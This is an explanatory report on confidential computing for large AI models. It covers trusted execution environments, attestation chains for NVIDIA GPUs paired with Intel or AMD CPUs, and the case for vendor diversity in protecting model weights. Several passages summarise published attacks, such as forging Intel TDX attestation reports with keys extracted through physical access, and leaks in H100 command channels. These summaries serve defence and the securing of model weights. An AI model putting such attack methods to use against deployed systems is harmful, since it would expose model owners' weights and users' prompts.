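# Vendor choice in confidential GPU computing for large models

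## Confidential computing and why the number of vendors matters

Confidential computing is the practice of running software on a machine whose owner cannot read the data being processed. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but a processor has to decrypt data to use them, and anyone in control of the machine can then copy them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this with circuits in the processor that seal off part of the memory from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. Chipmakers developed the technique for CPUs, and according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, NVIDIA's H100 became the first GPU to support it in 2023. Large AI models are now an important use for it, because the company that trains a model often runs it on somebody else's hardware.

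### Three parties to one computation

*Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) distinguishes three parties. The model owner wants to hide the model's architecture and weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, from everyone else. The user wants to hide prompts and answers from both the model owner and the operator, the company running the machines. The operator, which may be a cloud provider or a customer's own data centre, has little to hide but wants to be able to prove to the other two that it cannot see their data.

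These wishes conflict because inference multiplies the prompt by the weights, which requires both in readable form. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, would avoid the conflict, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference requires. The prompt and weights therefore have to exist in readable form somewhere on the operator's premises.

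A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated place to run code. Its memory cannot be read by the operator, the operating system or the hypervisor, the program that shares one physical machine among several virtual ones. The hardware also disables breakpoints, traces and performance counters inside the TEE, because an observer could use any of them to learn about the code or data there. Some TEEs hold a single process. A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine run inside a CPU's TEE, as with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. It can hold an operating system with its drivers and inference software, but this puts more code that might contain a flaw inside the boundary.

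### How the key reaches the weights

Isolation is of little use to a model owner who cannot tell a real TEE from an imitation. Attestation solves this problem with a signed report that identifies the hardware and the software it has loaded, which a remote party can check. The report identifies software by its measurement, a cryptographic hash that changes if anyone alters the code. The signature depends on a root of trust, the key and circuitry that the manufacturer fixed in the chip. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an internet standards document, calls the machine the attester and its report evidence. A verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party acts on the result.

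Suppose a model owner has rented machines from a cloud company. The owner encrypts the weights on its own machines and uploads them to ordinary storage. The decryption key stays in a key management service, a server that releases keys only under set conditions. The operator then starts a TEE containing an inference program and copies the encrypted weights into the TEE. All three parties can inspect the program's source code. The program contains no secrets, because anyone could extract them from its image.

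Inside the TEE, the program generates a new public and private key pair and requests a report from the hardware. The hardware signs a report containing the program's measurement and the new public key, and the program sends it to the key service. The key service checks that the signature traces back to a root of trust it accepts and that the measurement matches the approved program. If both checks pass, it encrypts the weight-decryption key with the public key from the report and sends the result back. The message travels over the operator's network, but the operator cannot decrypt it because the private key never left the TEE. The program recovers the weight-decryption key, decrypts the weights inside the TEE and loads the model. A user's device can run the same checks before it encrypts a prompt so that only the TEE can decrypt it.

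The sequence has several weak points besides the hardware. Running the key service on the operator's cloud is convenient, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an intruder who captures the owner's administrator account could edit the release policy and decrypt the weights without attacking any TEE. If the owner forgets to withdraw approval from an old, flawed version of the inference program, an attacker can start that version and collect the key. Careful administration can prevent both attacks, but it can do little about a stolen signing key. An attacker who has one can write a report for a TEE that does not exist, put their own public key in it, and receive the weight-decryption key even though the key service is working as designed.

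### Why the CPU is not enough

When a large model runs, the CPU mostly organises the work, while an accelerator such as a GPU, Google TPU or AWS Trainium does the heavy arithmetic. The accelerator is a separate device, and the weights have to be in its memory in readable form. If the TEE covers only the CPU, an attacker can read the weights without attacking the TEE, either from the accelerator, from the link between the CPU and the accelerator, or through the accelerator's debugging features.

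A confidential accelerator, which has its own isolation, encrypted links and attestation, can extend the boundary in two ways. In the more self-contained version, the key service releases the key directly to the accelerator, and the host machine only forwards data it cannot read. In the other, a TEE on the CPU decrypts the data and re-encrypts it for the accelerator, so two TEEs are involved. NVIDIA's GPUs work the second way when the operator turns on confidential mode, which activates their TEE features.

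A bridged accelerator has no TEE of its own and relies on a CPU TEE or a locked-down host for protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe bridging as "not airtight", because in their version the data travel to the accelerator unencrypted. Two open protocols help standardise the connection between CPU and device. A device uses SPDM to prove its identity and set up keys, and TDISP governs its admission into a confidential virtual machine.

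### How a large model runs and how it divides

A language model answers a prompt in two phases. During prefill it processes the prompt's tokens (words or fragments of words) in parallel, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. During decode it produces the answer one token at a time. Each new token requires another pass through the weights, so decode speed usually depends more on how fast memory can deliver numbers than on how fast the chip can multiply them.

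The KV cache links prefill and decode. It stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens, which decode reads at every step instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with the length of the conversation. Because the model computes it from the prompt, it needs the same protection as the prompt.

A model too large for one accelerator has to be spread over several. A layer split, or pipeline parallelism, puts consecutive layers on different accelerators. Each device passes data to the next only at the boundary between their layers, so traffic is modest, but a single request has to go through the devices one after another. Tensor parallelism divides every layer across the accelerators, so they all work at once. However, they have to exchange results at each layer before continuing, which requires very fast links and means that a slow device slows down the rest. With either method, each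 device holds its part of the weights in readable form, so each device still needs a TEE.

### One vendor or several

A cloud may contain many thousands of accelerators that all depend on one company's design and signing keys. A flaw in the design affects every machine that uses it, and an attacker with a leaked key can deceive every key service that accepts that vendor. Vendor diversity means having hardware available whose designs and roots of trust come from different companies, so that one failure need not break all of it.

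The historical case for diversity is reasonable but not conclusive. In *TeeDAO*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) review a decade of attacks and find that different TEEs tend to fail differently. Researchers broke Intel's SGX largely through speculative execution and side channels, and attacked AMD's SEV through weaknesses in how it encrypts memory and protects its integrity. Xu, Dong and colleagues therefore assume that an attacker needs a separate exploit for each kind of hardware. This assumption is weaker wherever vendors share a component, a supplier or a way of connecting memory that someone with physical access can tap. Counting TEE types can also overstate the diversity of vendors. Two of the three types in the *TeeDAO* prototype (SGX and TDX) come from Intel.

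A second vendor therefore helps only if it is independent of the first and can run the model, with enough memory, working software and a TEE that extends to the accelerator. AI companies buy varied hardware mainly to get more computing capacity, so many of these purchases do not meet that standard. elsiejang1 notes that Anthropic uses NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and AWS Trainium, and that OpenAI has made agreements with AMD and Broadcom. Each additional platform receives a copy of the weights, so the weights are only as safe as the least secure chip that holds them.

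### What the weights are thought to need

The pressure to protect model weights comes largely from fear of theft by states. A thief who has the weights can run the model without restrictions or monitoring, and the owner cannot revoke them as they could a password. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should withstand. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, which include many intelligence agencies. SL5 should plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the few most capable states. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about much of what the upper levels require, but they agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was a strategic next step.

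RAND sets three conditions for the TEE at SL4. The TEE must resist physical attack, which GPU implementations did not do in 2024. The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and stay there. The TEE must also run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's response. The condition on the key is stricter than the release sequence described above, in which an outside service holds the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that this condition effectively requires the key service to run inside the TEE.

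For models in production at SL5, RAND recommends a device modelled on the hardware security module, the tamper-resistant box in which certificate authorities keep their most valuable keys. The weights, not just their keys, would exist only inside the device. It would allow inference and limited fine-tuning, but its circuits, rather than its software, would make it impossible to output the weights. RAND knew of no existing device of this kind.

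In a later draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn these aims into demands on chipmakers. They ask for accelerators that encrypt the links between chips and control access to their own memory, so that the memory stays protected even when the host is compromised. They observe that NVIDIA's Blackwell generation still relies on a CPU TEE for memory isolation and code verification, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Such features have to enter a chip's design years before it goes on sale, so a model owner cannot get a second qualifying vendor simply by placing an order.

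### Alternatives, links in a chain and joint holders

RAND also asks for independent layers of defence, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and counts a layer only if it should hold when all the others have failed. By that test, buying from two vendors may or may not add a layer, depending on how the system combines their products.

Two vendors are alternatives when the model can run on either one's hardware. If one vendor's security is broken, the model's owner can remove that vendor from the key service's approved list and move the work to the other. This helps keep the service running and limits further exposure, but it doesn't recover weights that an attacker has already taken. While both vendors' hardware holds live copies of the model, an attacker can target whichever is less secure.

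When security depends on every vendor's protections holding, each additional vendor is another company to trust. For example, if a confidential virtual machine on one company's CPU sends readable weights through an encrypted channel to another company's GPU, a break in either company's protections can expose the model.

Vendors are joint holders when an attacker must break all of them. The usual tool is secret sharing, which splits a value into random-looking pieces that reveal it only when enough of them are combined. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built this way for the messaging service Signal. It spreads the protection of each user's recovery key over Intel, AMD and Amazon TEEs in three different clouds, so an attacker who breaks any two of them still cannot reconstruct the key. Thiergart and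 colleagues apply the same principle to network links between sites, where they require two encryption devices from different suppliers in series. An eavesdropper has to defeat both devices, but for uptime they form a chain, since either can cut the connection.

The risk of exposure depends on how the weights are held across vendors. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two vendors has a 10 per cent chance of a serious break in a given year, independently of the other. If the weights are readable on both vendors' systems, whether as alternatives or as links in a chain, the chance of exposure is 19 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If the weights are held jointly, so that both must be broken to expose them, the chance is 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1). Adding a 2 per cent chance of a flaw common to both vendors raises the joint figure to about 3 per cent, most of it due to the common flaw.

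Joint holding is much harder to arrange for a model than for a messaging key. Signal's users rarely need to recover a key, recovery takes 365 milliseconds, and the pieces are combined on the user's own phone. A model owner could split the weight-decryption key among three vendors, but if one TEE then reassembled it and decrypted the weights, a break in that TEE would expose the whole model. If the weights themselves stayed in shares, the accelerators would have to compute on the shares. A language model's computation consists mostly of multiplications, and Xu and colleagues note that multiplications on shares take several rounds of communication between the holders, while additions are local.

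## How an NVIDIA GPU is joined to a confidential virtual machine

In a shared cloud, an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode works as an extension of a confidential virtual machine. The hypervisor assigns a whole GPU to the virtual machine, which controls it through NVIDIA's driver. The CPU blocks all attached devices from accessing the virtual machine's private memory. The GPU and CPU communicate over PCIe, a standard connection that the cloud operator can tap. Before any weights move, the driver and the GPU must agree on encryption keys, and the GPU must prove that it is genuine.

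### Booting into confidential mode

The untrusted host starts the process by changing the mode setting in a small memory chip attached to the GPU. It then resets the GPU, because the setting takes effect only at the next boot. The H100 has three modes. CC-Off is ordinary operation, and CC-On activates every protection. CC-DevTools imitates the workflow of CC-On but leaves the performance counters available for debugging, so it is unsuitable for secrets. The tenant has to check the GPU later, partly because a dishonest operator could choose the wrong mode.

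During the reset, the GPU's firmware erases any state and memory left by the previous user. It sets up a hardware firewall before it enables PCIe, so the host cannot reach the GPU until the firewall is in place.

Secure boot restricts the GPU to firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Several small processors inside the GPU start in sequence. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 study of the H100 by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, pieces together the order from driver code, patents and a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first. Its permanent boot code checks its firmware, and on some boards a separate Microchip controller checks it too. The FSP then verifies and starts the software of the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU. According to the forum post, the GSP starts SEC2, a processor dedicated to security.

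The GSP's software comes with the driver, so NVIDIA can update it without changing the chip. The driver places the software in memory that the host can alter, but an altered copy would fail the signature check.

### The session and the signed report

The driver next opens an SPDM session with the GSP. They perform a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which two parties compute the same secret number without sending it over the connection, and derive all their session keys from that secret. An H100 has 44 of these keys. The GSP uses six for commands, memory transfers and fault reports, and SEC2 uses another six. The other 32 belong to the copy engines, the circuits that move data in and out of the GPU. Each of the eight copy engines has four keys, one per direction for ordinary programs and one per direction for the operating system's kernel.

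A Diffie-Hellman exchange alone doesn't authenticate the other party, so the driver also needs a signed report from the GPU. The root of trust for this report is a unique private key that NVIDIA burns into fuses in each GPU and never exposes to software, firmware or the host.

This identity key signs a certificate for a separate attestation key, which signs the report. The GPU produces the attestation key as it boots by combining a fused secret with measurements of its firmware. The report has room for 64 measurements of components such as firmware and configuration settings, and it also identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware.

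Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues describe how software in the confidential virtual machine requests the report in *Seamless Attestation of Intel® TDX and NVIDIA H100 TEEs*. The request includes a nonce, a fresh random number, so that an old report cannot be passed off as new.

### Checking the report

A verifier first establishes that the signature came from a real NVIDIA GPU by following a chain of five certificates, from the attestation key's certificate up to NVIDIA's root certificate. The driver supplies part of this chain, including a copy of the root. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier substitutes its own copy. The verifier also queries an NVIDIA server, using the standard Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.

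The verifier then compares the measurements with reference integrity manifests (RIMs), signed files in which NVIDIA lists the values it expects for each version of the driver and VBIOS. If any measurement doesn't match, the GPU fails the check. If they all match, the tenant can switch the GPU to its ready state. In CC-On mode, the driver accepts no work until the GPU is in that state.

NVIDIA (2025) warns in its release notes that a GPU in CC-DevTools mode is already marked ready when it starts. A tenant who skipped attestation and relied on the ready state alone could therefore load secrets into a GPU in debugging mode, even though that GPU would have failed attestation.

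The tenant can send the report to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) or run a verifier inside the confidential virtual machine. NRAS returns a signed token that other services can check. NVIDIA offers local verification for sites cut off from the internet, but warns that revocation data at these sites may be out of date.

A model owner also needs evidence about the CPU, because the virtual machine handles the weights before the GPU does. Yeluri and colleagues recommend that an Intel service check the CPU's report, forward the GPU's report to NRAS and combine the results in one token. The key service would send the decryption key to the virtual machine only after both reports pass.

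NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says this exchange typically happens once, at start-up. Attestation therefore does not delay individual prompts. However, if NVIDIA later revokes a GPU's certificate, a model already running on that GPU will keep running unless its owner repeats the check.

### Carrying data and commands across PCIe

The weights can now move to the GPU. Software in the virtual machine encrypts them in private memory and copies the result to a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the GPU can reach. The host can reach this buffer too, but it holds only encrypted data. A copy engine fetches the data, checks that it hasn't been altered and decrypts it inside the GPU's protected memory. Results return by the same route. NVIDIA's design also encrypts and signs commands and GPU programs before they cross PCIe.

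The encryption method, AES-GCM, attaches a tag to each message, and the tag no longer matches if anyone changes the message. Each message also uses a new 96-bit number called an initialization vector. The sender and receiver each keep their own count of these numbers, so if an attacker resends an old message, the receiver tries to decrypt it with the wrong number and the tag check fails.

Reusing a number with the same key would weaken the encryption, so the software has to change keys before the numbers run out. NVIDIA's August 2025 release could not do this on Blackwell GPUs or in Hopper's multi-GPU mode. In the Hopper mode, running out of numbers crashed the application, and the tenant had to restart the virtual machine to get new keys.

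Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe a more direct route that uses TDISP. Once the virtual machine has admitted the GPU, the GPU can access the virtual machine's private memory without a bounce buffer, while hardware encrypts the PCIe link. The CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support TDISP.

Software support has arrived later than the hardware. Gu and colleagues note that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs both still used bounce buffers with version 590 of NVIDIA's driver. Linux first supported PCIe link encryption and device authentication in February 2026.

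### What the GPU seals off

The GPU reserves most of its memory, perhaps 90 per cent, as a compute protected region, which holds the unencrypted weights and prompts. A firewall blocks access to this region from the host and from other GPUs connected by NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs.

Inside the GPU, once a compute engine has accessed the protected region, the hardware stops it from accessing memory outside that region. Copy engines can move data out, but they encrypt it first. A faulty GPU program therefore cannot write unencrypted weights directly to memory that the host can read.

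The host normally controls a GPU by reading and writing its registers, small storage locations that hold settings and status. In confidential mode, a filter hides most of them. Gu and colleagues tested the filter by reading the H100's entire 16-megabyte register window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. The share of reads that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94 per cent with confidential mode off to 0.02 per cent, or 1,042 locations, with it on. NVIDIA does not publish what most of the registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether those 1,042 are harmless. Gu and colleagues asked the company to explain them.

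In CC-On mode, the GPU disables its performance counters and its JTAG port, a debugging connection that engineers use to inspect chips. Data centres manage servers through a separate small computer on the motherboard. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that this computer can read only basic information about the GPU's health in confidential mode.

A CPU encrypts the memory of a confidential virtual machine, but the H100 leaves its own memory unencrypted and relies on access control to protect the data. Its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is in the same package as the processor, and NVIDIA considers it secure against everyday physical attack tools. NVIDIA's threat model covers someone who taps the PCIe connection but excludes someone who opens the package and probes the wiring inside. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) identifies this exclusion as the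 reason the memory is unencrypted.

The earlier Ampere prototype also relied on access control. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list only one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, as encrypting traffic to its memory. That card's memory chips are outside the GPU package, where an attacker could reach the wiring more easily. The notes list no such encryption for the B200, which uses HBM.

NVIDIA promises that its newest generation, Rubin, will protect GPU memory, but does not specify whether the HBM is encrypted. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*, Rubin encrypts data in transit on every bus, but this does not establish whether data stored in HBM are encrypted too. A model owner aiming for RAND's SL4, which requires a TEE that resists physical attack, would need to know whether they are.

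### From Ampere to Rubin

NVIDIA based its first attempt at confidential GPU computing, a prototype for the Ampere generation, on copy protection for films. Its GPUs could already reserve an area of memory for decrypted video and stop most of the chip's engines from copying the frames elsewhere. In the prototype, only SEC2 could move data out of the protected area, and it encrypted the data first. The prototype kept data confidential but not code, and it could not stop an attacker from tampering with either. An attacker might therefore have changed the program to produce wrong answers without reading the data.

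Microsoft worked with NVIDIA on Ampere Protected Memory, a feature for the A100, and offered it to selected Azure customers. Microsoft also described what a complete confidential GPU would need, including hardware encryption of NVLink traffic between GPUs.

Hopper was the first NVIDIA GPU generation with full support for confidential computing. It protected code as well as data, and added an on-chip root of trust and a boot process that records what the GPU has loaded. NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute* dates early access on the H100 to July 2023 and general access to April 2024. At first, a confidential virtual machine could use only one GPU, which ruled out any model too large for its memory.

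For Hopper, NVIDIA introduced a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs in a server, and the four switches that connect them, to one confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA extended attestation to the switches but left NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed. Someone who tapped those links could read the data passing between GPUs. Under tensor parallelism, that data would include intermediate results from every layer, which depend on the user's prompt. The mode works only in air-cooled servers with eight GPUs, and a tenant cannot use it for a smaller group of GPUs.

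Blackwell added dedicated hardware to encrypt NVLink traffic. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, NVIDIA staff say this hardware runs at close to the link's full speed. Software support came later. In August 2025, NVIDIA's white paper described encrypted groups of up to eight Blackwell GPUs, but that month's release notes still limited each virtual machine to one GPU. A user in the forum thread later reported eight B200s working with the 590 driver. By July 2026, NVIDIA listed support for up to eight B200s or B300s.

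How an operator can divide a server depends on the software it uses. NVIDIA's 2025 release allows several confidential virtual machines on one server, each with its own GPU. But for confidential containers, which package applications for cloud servers, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* requires every GPU on the host to be in confidential mode and assigned to the same virtual machine.

Rubin extends the protected domain from one server to a rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72 combines 72 GPUs with 36 NVIDIA Vera CPUs, and NVIDIA describes the whole rack, including its connections, as a single security domain. The company called it the first rack-scale TEE at a briefing reported in CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. The systems entered volume production in June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A model that needs more than eight GPUs could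 then run within one protected domain instead of across several separately protected servers.

NVIDIA now also offers a bare-metal option, which has no confidential virtual machine. The tenant controls a dedicated host and all its software. NVIDIA places the infrastructure owner outside the trust boundary, but the tenant's host software and administrators remain inside it, so this option does not protect a tenant from the person administering the host on the tenant's behalf. It could suit an AI company that rents whole machines.

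### What independent researchers found

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel driver but not of the GPU's firmware or much of CUDA, the software through which programs use the GPU. In the *Demystified* study, researchers at IBM and Ohio State University tried to work out what happens inside. They presented a revised version, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, at the MLSys conference in 2026.

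The researchers added code to the open driver to record its traffic with the GPU. To observe the closed parts of CUDA, they substituted a modified encryption library that recorded which keys CUDA used. They also read the shared memory from the hypervisor's side, as a dishonest operator could. Their server had eight H100s, but its software did not support confidential mode across several GPUs, so they tested one at a time. The experiments therefore don't cover NVLink encryption or GPU generations after the H100.

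Gu and colleagues identified six routes for data between the virtual machine and the GPU. The clearest leak was in the route that carries the driver's commands to the GSP. The contents of commands were encrypted, but the headers and the pointers marking the next command were readable. An attacker could find them by scanning memory for a table whose first entry is its own address, then follow the GPU's activity and sometimes infer the type of command. By changing the pointers, the attacker might also cause the GPU to skip, repeat or reorder commands. The researchers judged that this could partly undermine the integrity of the computation.

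A second route, used for memory transfers between the driver and the GSP, leaked timing information, so an observer could estimate the size of a transfer without decrypting it. The researchers recorded 4,394 transfers over the life of one virtual machine, and those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes.

They considered a leak in the reporting of memory faults to be low risk. It revealed when a fault had occurred, but faults are rare and their details were encrypted.

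The other weaknesses involved SEC2, which can decrypt but not encrypt. When it finishes erasing a block of memory, it sends the driver an unprotected completion signal, which an attacker on the host could alter. The commands to erase memory are also readable, although SEC2 checks their signatures and would reject altered ones. The researchers also found unprotected queue data in unified memory, which gives the CPU and GPU a common set of addresses. An attacker might use the queue data to point SEC2 to a false command, but the signature check should stop SEC2 from running it.

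None of these experiments recovered weights or prompts, but they show that a host can learn about the timing and kind of work a GPU is doing, and in some cases may be able to interfere with it. The researchers could examine the most important route least, because it runs through CUDA, whose main components are closed source. CUDA handles the transfer of weights, prompts and GPU programs. The researchers could see which keys it obtained but not everything it did with them. They marked the security of this route as unknown and called their account of it reasoned speculation.

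The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. The MLSys paper mentions no reply. It says that newer drivers use separate keys for memory-erasing commands, whereas earlier drivers reused a key from another channel, but it does not link this change to the researchers' report. The researchers' recommendations included encrypting the exposed command data and making the duration of transfers less revealing.

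### Services that every deployment shares

Two data centres run by different companies still both depend on NVIDIA for the means to check their GPUs. The table lists the likely effects of a failure in each shared service.

| Shared service | If it becomes unavailable | If an attacker gains control of its signing key |
|---|---|---|
| Device certificates | NVIDIA cannot certify new GPUs | Imitation GPUs can pass as genuine |
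| Reference values (RIMs) | Verifiers without stored copies cannot approve a GPU | Altered firmware can appear approved |
| Revocation (OCSP) | Owners must refuse new work or rely on old data | Revoked GPUs can appear valid |
| Remote attestation (NRAS) | Key services that require its tokens withhold their keys | Tokens can vouch for GPUs that do not exist |
| Firmware | Security fixes do not reach GPUs | GPUs can start hostile firmware |

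The damage depends on which key the attacker obtains. With the fused key from one GPU, an attacker could imitate that GPU anywhere until NVIDIA revoked its certificate. With a key that certifies GPUs, the attacker could create new identities faster than NVIDIA could revoke them one by one, so NVIDIA would have to revoke the certificate for the stolen key itself. If the stolen key were the root key, every verifier would need a new root certificate.

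Breaking into a server is less serious than stealing a signing key. NVIDIA signs its reference files, for example, so an intruder on the server that distributes them could withhold a file but not forge one. If hostile firmware passed the boot check, comparing its measurements with the reference values should still expose it. That second check would fail if the firmware could falsify its own measurements, or if the attacker could also sign false reference values.

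A flaw in genuine firmware is a more ordinary danger because it requires no stolen key. The GPU accepts the firmware's signature, and the measurements match the references until NVIDIA discovers the flaw and withdraws its approval. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the status of each firmware version's reference file, including whether NVIDIA has put the file's certificate on hold. NVIDIA also does not support downgrading its Hopper server firmware from version 1.8.0 or later to version 1.7.1 or earlier, which makes it harder for an operator to bring back an old flaw.

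Model owners can reduce their dependence on NVIDIA's servers by running their own verifiers and keeping copies of the reference files. This helps during an outage but makes it more important to keep revocation data current. NVIDIA remains the root of trust, because a local verifier still accepts a GPU based on NVIDIA's signatures. Intel's attestation service does not check the GPU independently either, because it relies on NVIDIA's NRAS for that.

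## The choice of CPU and what depends on it

In most confidential GPU servers, NVIDIA vouches for the GPU, and Intel or AMD vouches for the CPU. A model owner can therefore choose between CPU vendors, but changing the CPU does nothing about a flaw in the GPU.

### What the GPU leaves to the CPU

Intel (2026) writes in the documentation for its attestation service that a GPU on its own is "not a complete TEE". One reason is that the confidential virtual machine decrypts the weights and each request's prompt before the driver encrypts them again for transfer to the GPU. Between those two steps, only the CPU's TEE protects them.

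The driver also runs inside the virtual machine. In the set-up NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes, the host has no NVIDIA driver. The driver holds the CPU's copies of the session keys and controls which programs the GPU runs. The GPU accepts commands from any software that has those keys.

The virtual machine's third job is to collect the GPU's attestation report and tie it to the CPU's. The GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU in an approved state answered a particular nonce, but not which virtual machine the GPU is serving. Software in the virtual machine makes that connection by requesting the GPU's report and submitting it with the CPU's. A verifier can trust this software only because the CPU's report includes a measurement of it.

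Designers link the CPU and GPU in similar ways. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential computing on the cluster manager Kubernetes, puts the GPU's evidence into a combined report for each machine, and a central service checks that evidence alongside the CPU's measurement. A draft submitted to the IETF for Intel and NVIDIA hardware in Microsoft's Azure cloud would require a cryptographic bond between the CPU, the virtual machine and the GPUs before a relying party releases anything.

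Intel's attestation service can check up to eight GPUs in one request. If NVIDIA's attestation service is down, Intel's returns an error instead of a token. Intel now offers a local GPU verifier that avoids the call to NVIDIA's attestation service, but it still gets its reference values and revocation data from NVIDIA.

### When only the CPU side fails

Even if the GPU works as designed, an attacker who can read the confidential virtual machine's memory can copy the weights as they load, read every prompt and answer, and take the session keys, which decrypt the traffic on the PCIe link. An attacker who can also change that memory can send the GPU commands, including commands to copy data out of its protected region. The GPU's firewall and secure boot would not stop these commands, because those protections are meant to keep out the host and the commands would appear to come from the GPU's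 rightful user.

A stolen CPU attestation key does more damage because the attacker can use it on other machines. A forged CPU report lets an unprotected virtual machine pass as an approved TEE, and the attacker then only has to add a real GPU's report to obtain the weights.

Researchers demonstrated the main steps of such an attack in 2025. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract attestation keys from a fully updated Intel machine in trusted status. The researchers used such a key to forge TDX reports. They then presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own and passed NVIDIA's attestation while running workloads with no TEE protection. They also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. According to CyberInsider, the researchers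 notified Intel, AMD and NVIDIA between April and August 2025, and all three acknowledged the findings and were considering mitigations. Intel and AMD treat such physical attacks as outside the scope of their protections, and SC Media reported that neither planned to issue a fix. Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot solve the problem on existing CPUs.

This attack defeated the connection between the two reports, which depends on the CPU. The researchers did not need to break the GPU, and its report was genuine. Chuang and colleagues suggest two defences: checking that the hardware is in a secure data centre, or releasing secrets only to individual CPUs known to be in one. Both put some trust back in the operator. Switching from Intel to AMD would not have been a reliable defence either, since physical attacks worked on both.

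### Which CPUs work with which GPUs

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that confidential computing on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs requires an Intel CPU with TDX or an AMD CPU with SEV. They recommend the newer SEV-SNP, which also protects memory from tampering. The table combines NVIDIA's list of supported platforms for confidential containers with what NVIDIA has published about its own CPUs.

| CPU | TEE on the CPU | GPUs for confidential mode |
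|---|---|---|
| AMD EPYC (Milan, Genoa) | SEV-SNP | H100, H200, B200, RTX PRO 6000 |
| Intel Xeon (Emerald Rapids, Granite Rapids) | TDX | H100, H200, B200, RTX PRO 6000 |
| NVIDIA Grace | None | None listed |
| NVIDIA Vera | Arm CCA | Rubin |

The table omits some configurations. NVIDIA has also benchmarked confidential mode on a B300 server with Intel TDX, and its *Reference Implementations* lists Intel's older Sapphire Rapids instead of Granite Rapids. NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* gives an example with AMD's EPYC 9555, which is newer than the AMD processors in the table. It also warns that support changes quickly, and that approval of one combination of GPU, connections and firmware does not automatically extend to another. An owner who wants to be able to switch from Intel to AMD in an emergency therefore needs to test the AMD configuration in advance.

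NVIDIA's Grace CPU is missing from this list, an important omission because NVIDIA pairs it with Blackwell GPUs in its GB200 systems. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, the company settled Grace's design before Arm had finished its Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) and chose not to delay the product.

By contrast, a user in another thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, asked whether all Grace-Blackwell chips lacked confidential computing, as the small GB10 does, and was told that the limitation was specific to the GB10. That answer may have been about the GPU alone, since Blackwell GPUs have TEE features. The other evidence suggests that Grace has no TEE. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers* says that Vera has CCA "unlike Grace", and TechSpot reports that NVIDIA did not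 offer confidential computing across CPU and GPU with Grace.

A Grace-based rack therefore cannot provide the CPU half of the chain, whatever its GPUs support. A model owner who wants confidential computing on Blackwell has to use servers with Intel or AMD CPUs, or rely on a locked-down host.

### Vera and the single-vendor chain

Vera, the successor to Grace, has a TEE. NVIDIA designed Vera's 88 cores and included Arm's CCA, which runs confidential virtual machines called realms. As Arm's *Realm Management Extension (RME)* explains, the hypervisor still manages the machine's resources, but a realm can protect its contents from the hypervisor. Vera encrypts the memory of each virtual machine with a separate key, according to an NVIDIA white paper reproduced in GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera CPU Architecture*.

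The bigger change from Intel and AMD hosts is the link to the GPU. Vera and Rubin communicate over NVLink-C2C, a coherent connection that lets each chip work directly on the other's memory and always see current data. The link carries up to 1.8 terabytes per second, seven times the bandwidth of the latest PCIe generation, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia announces full production for Vera CPU shipping later this year*. The hardware encrypts this link, and a realm can use TDISP to admit the GPU without a bounce buffer.

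The software is less settled than the hardware. NVIDIA's *Platform Software Patches and Configurations Addendum* lists changes NVIDIA makes to the Linux kernel to run CCA on Vera Rubin, including code for basic operations such as entering and leaving a realm. Most of these changes concern the host, which CCA does not trust, so they are better evidence of how ready the systems are than of whether they keep data confidential.

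The main argument for Vera is that NVIDIA can design the CPU, the GPU and the link between them to work together. With separate suppliers, a feature such as TDISP can't be used until every component supports it. Using a single supplier also means trusting fewer companies, since anyone who runs a model on NVIDIA GPUs already trusts NVIDIA with the weights.

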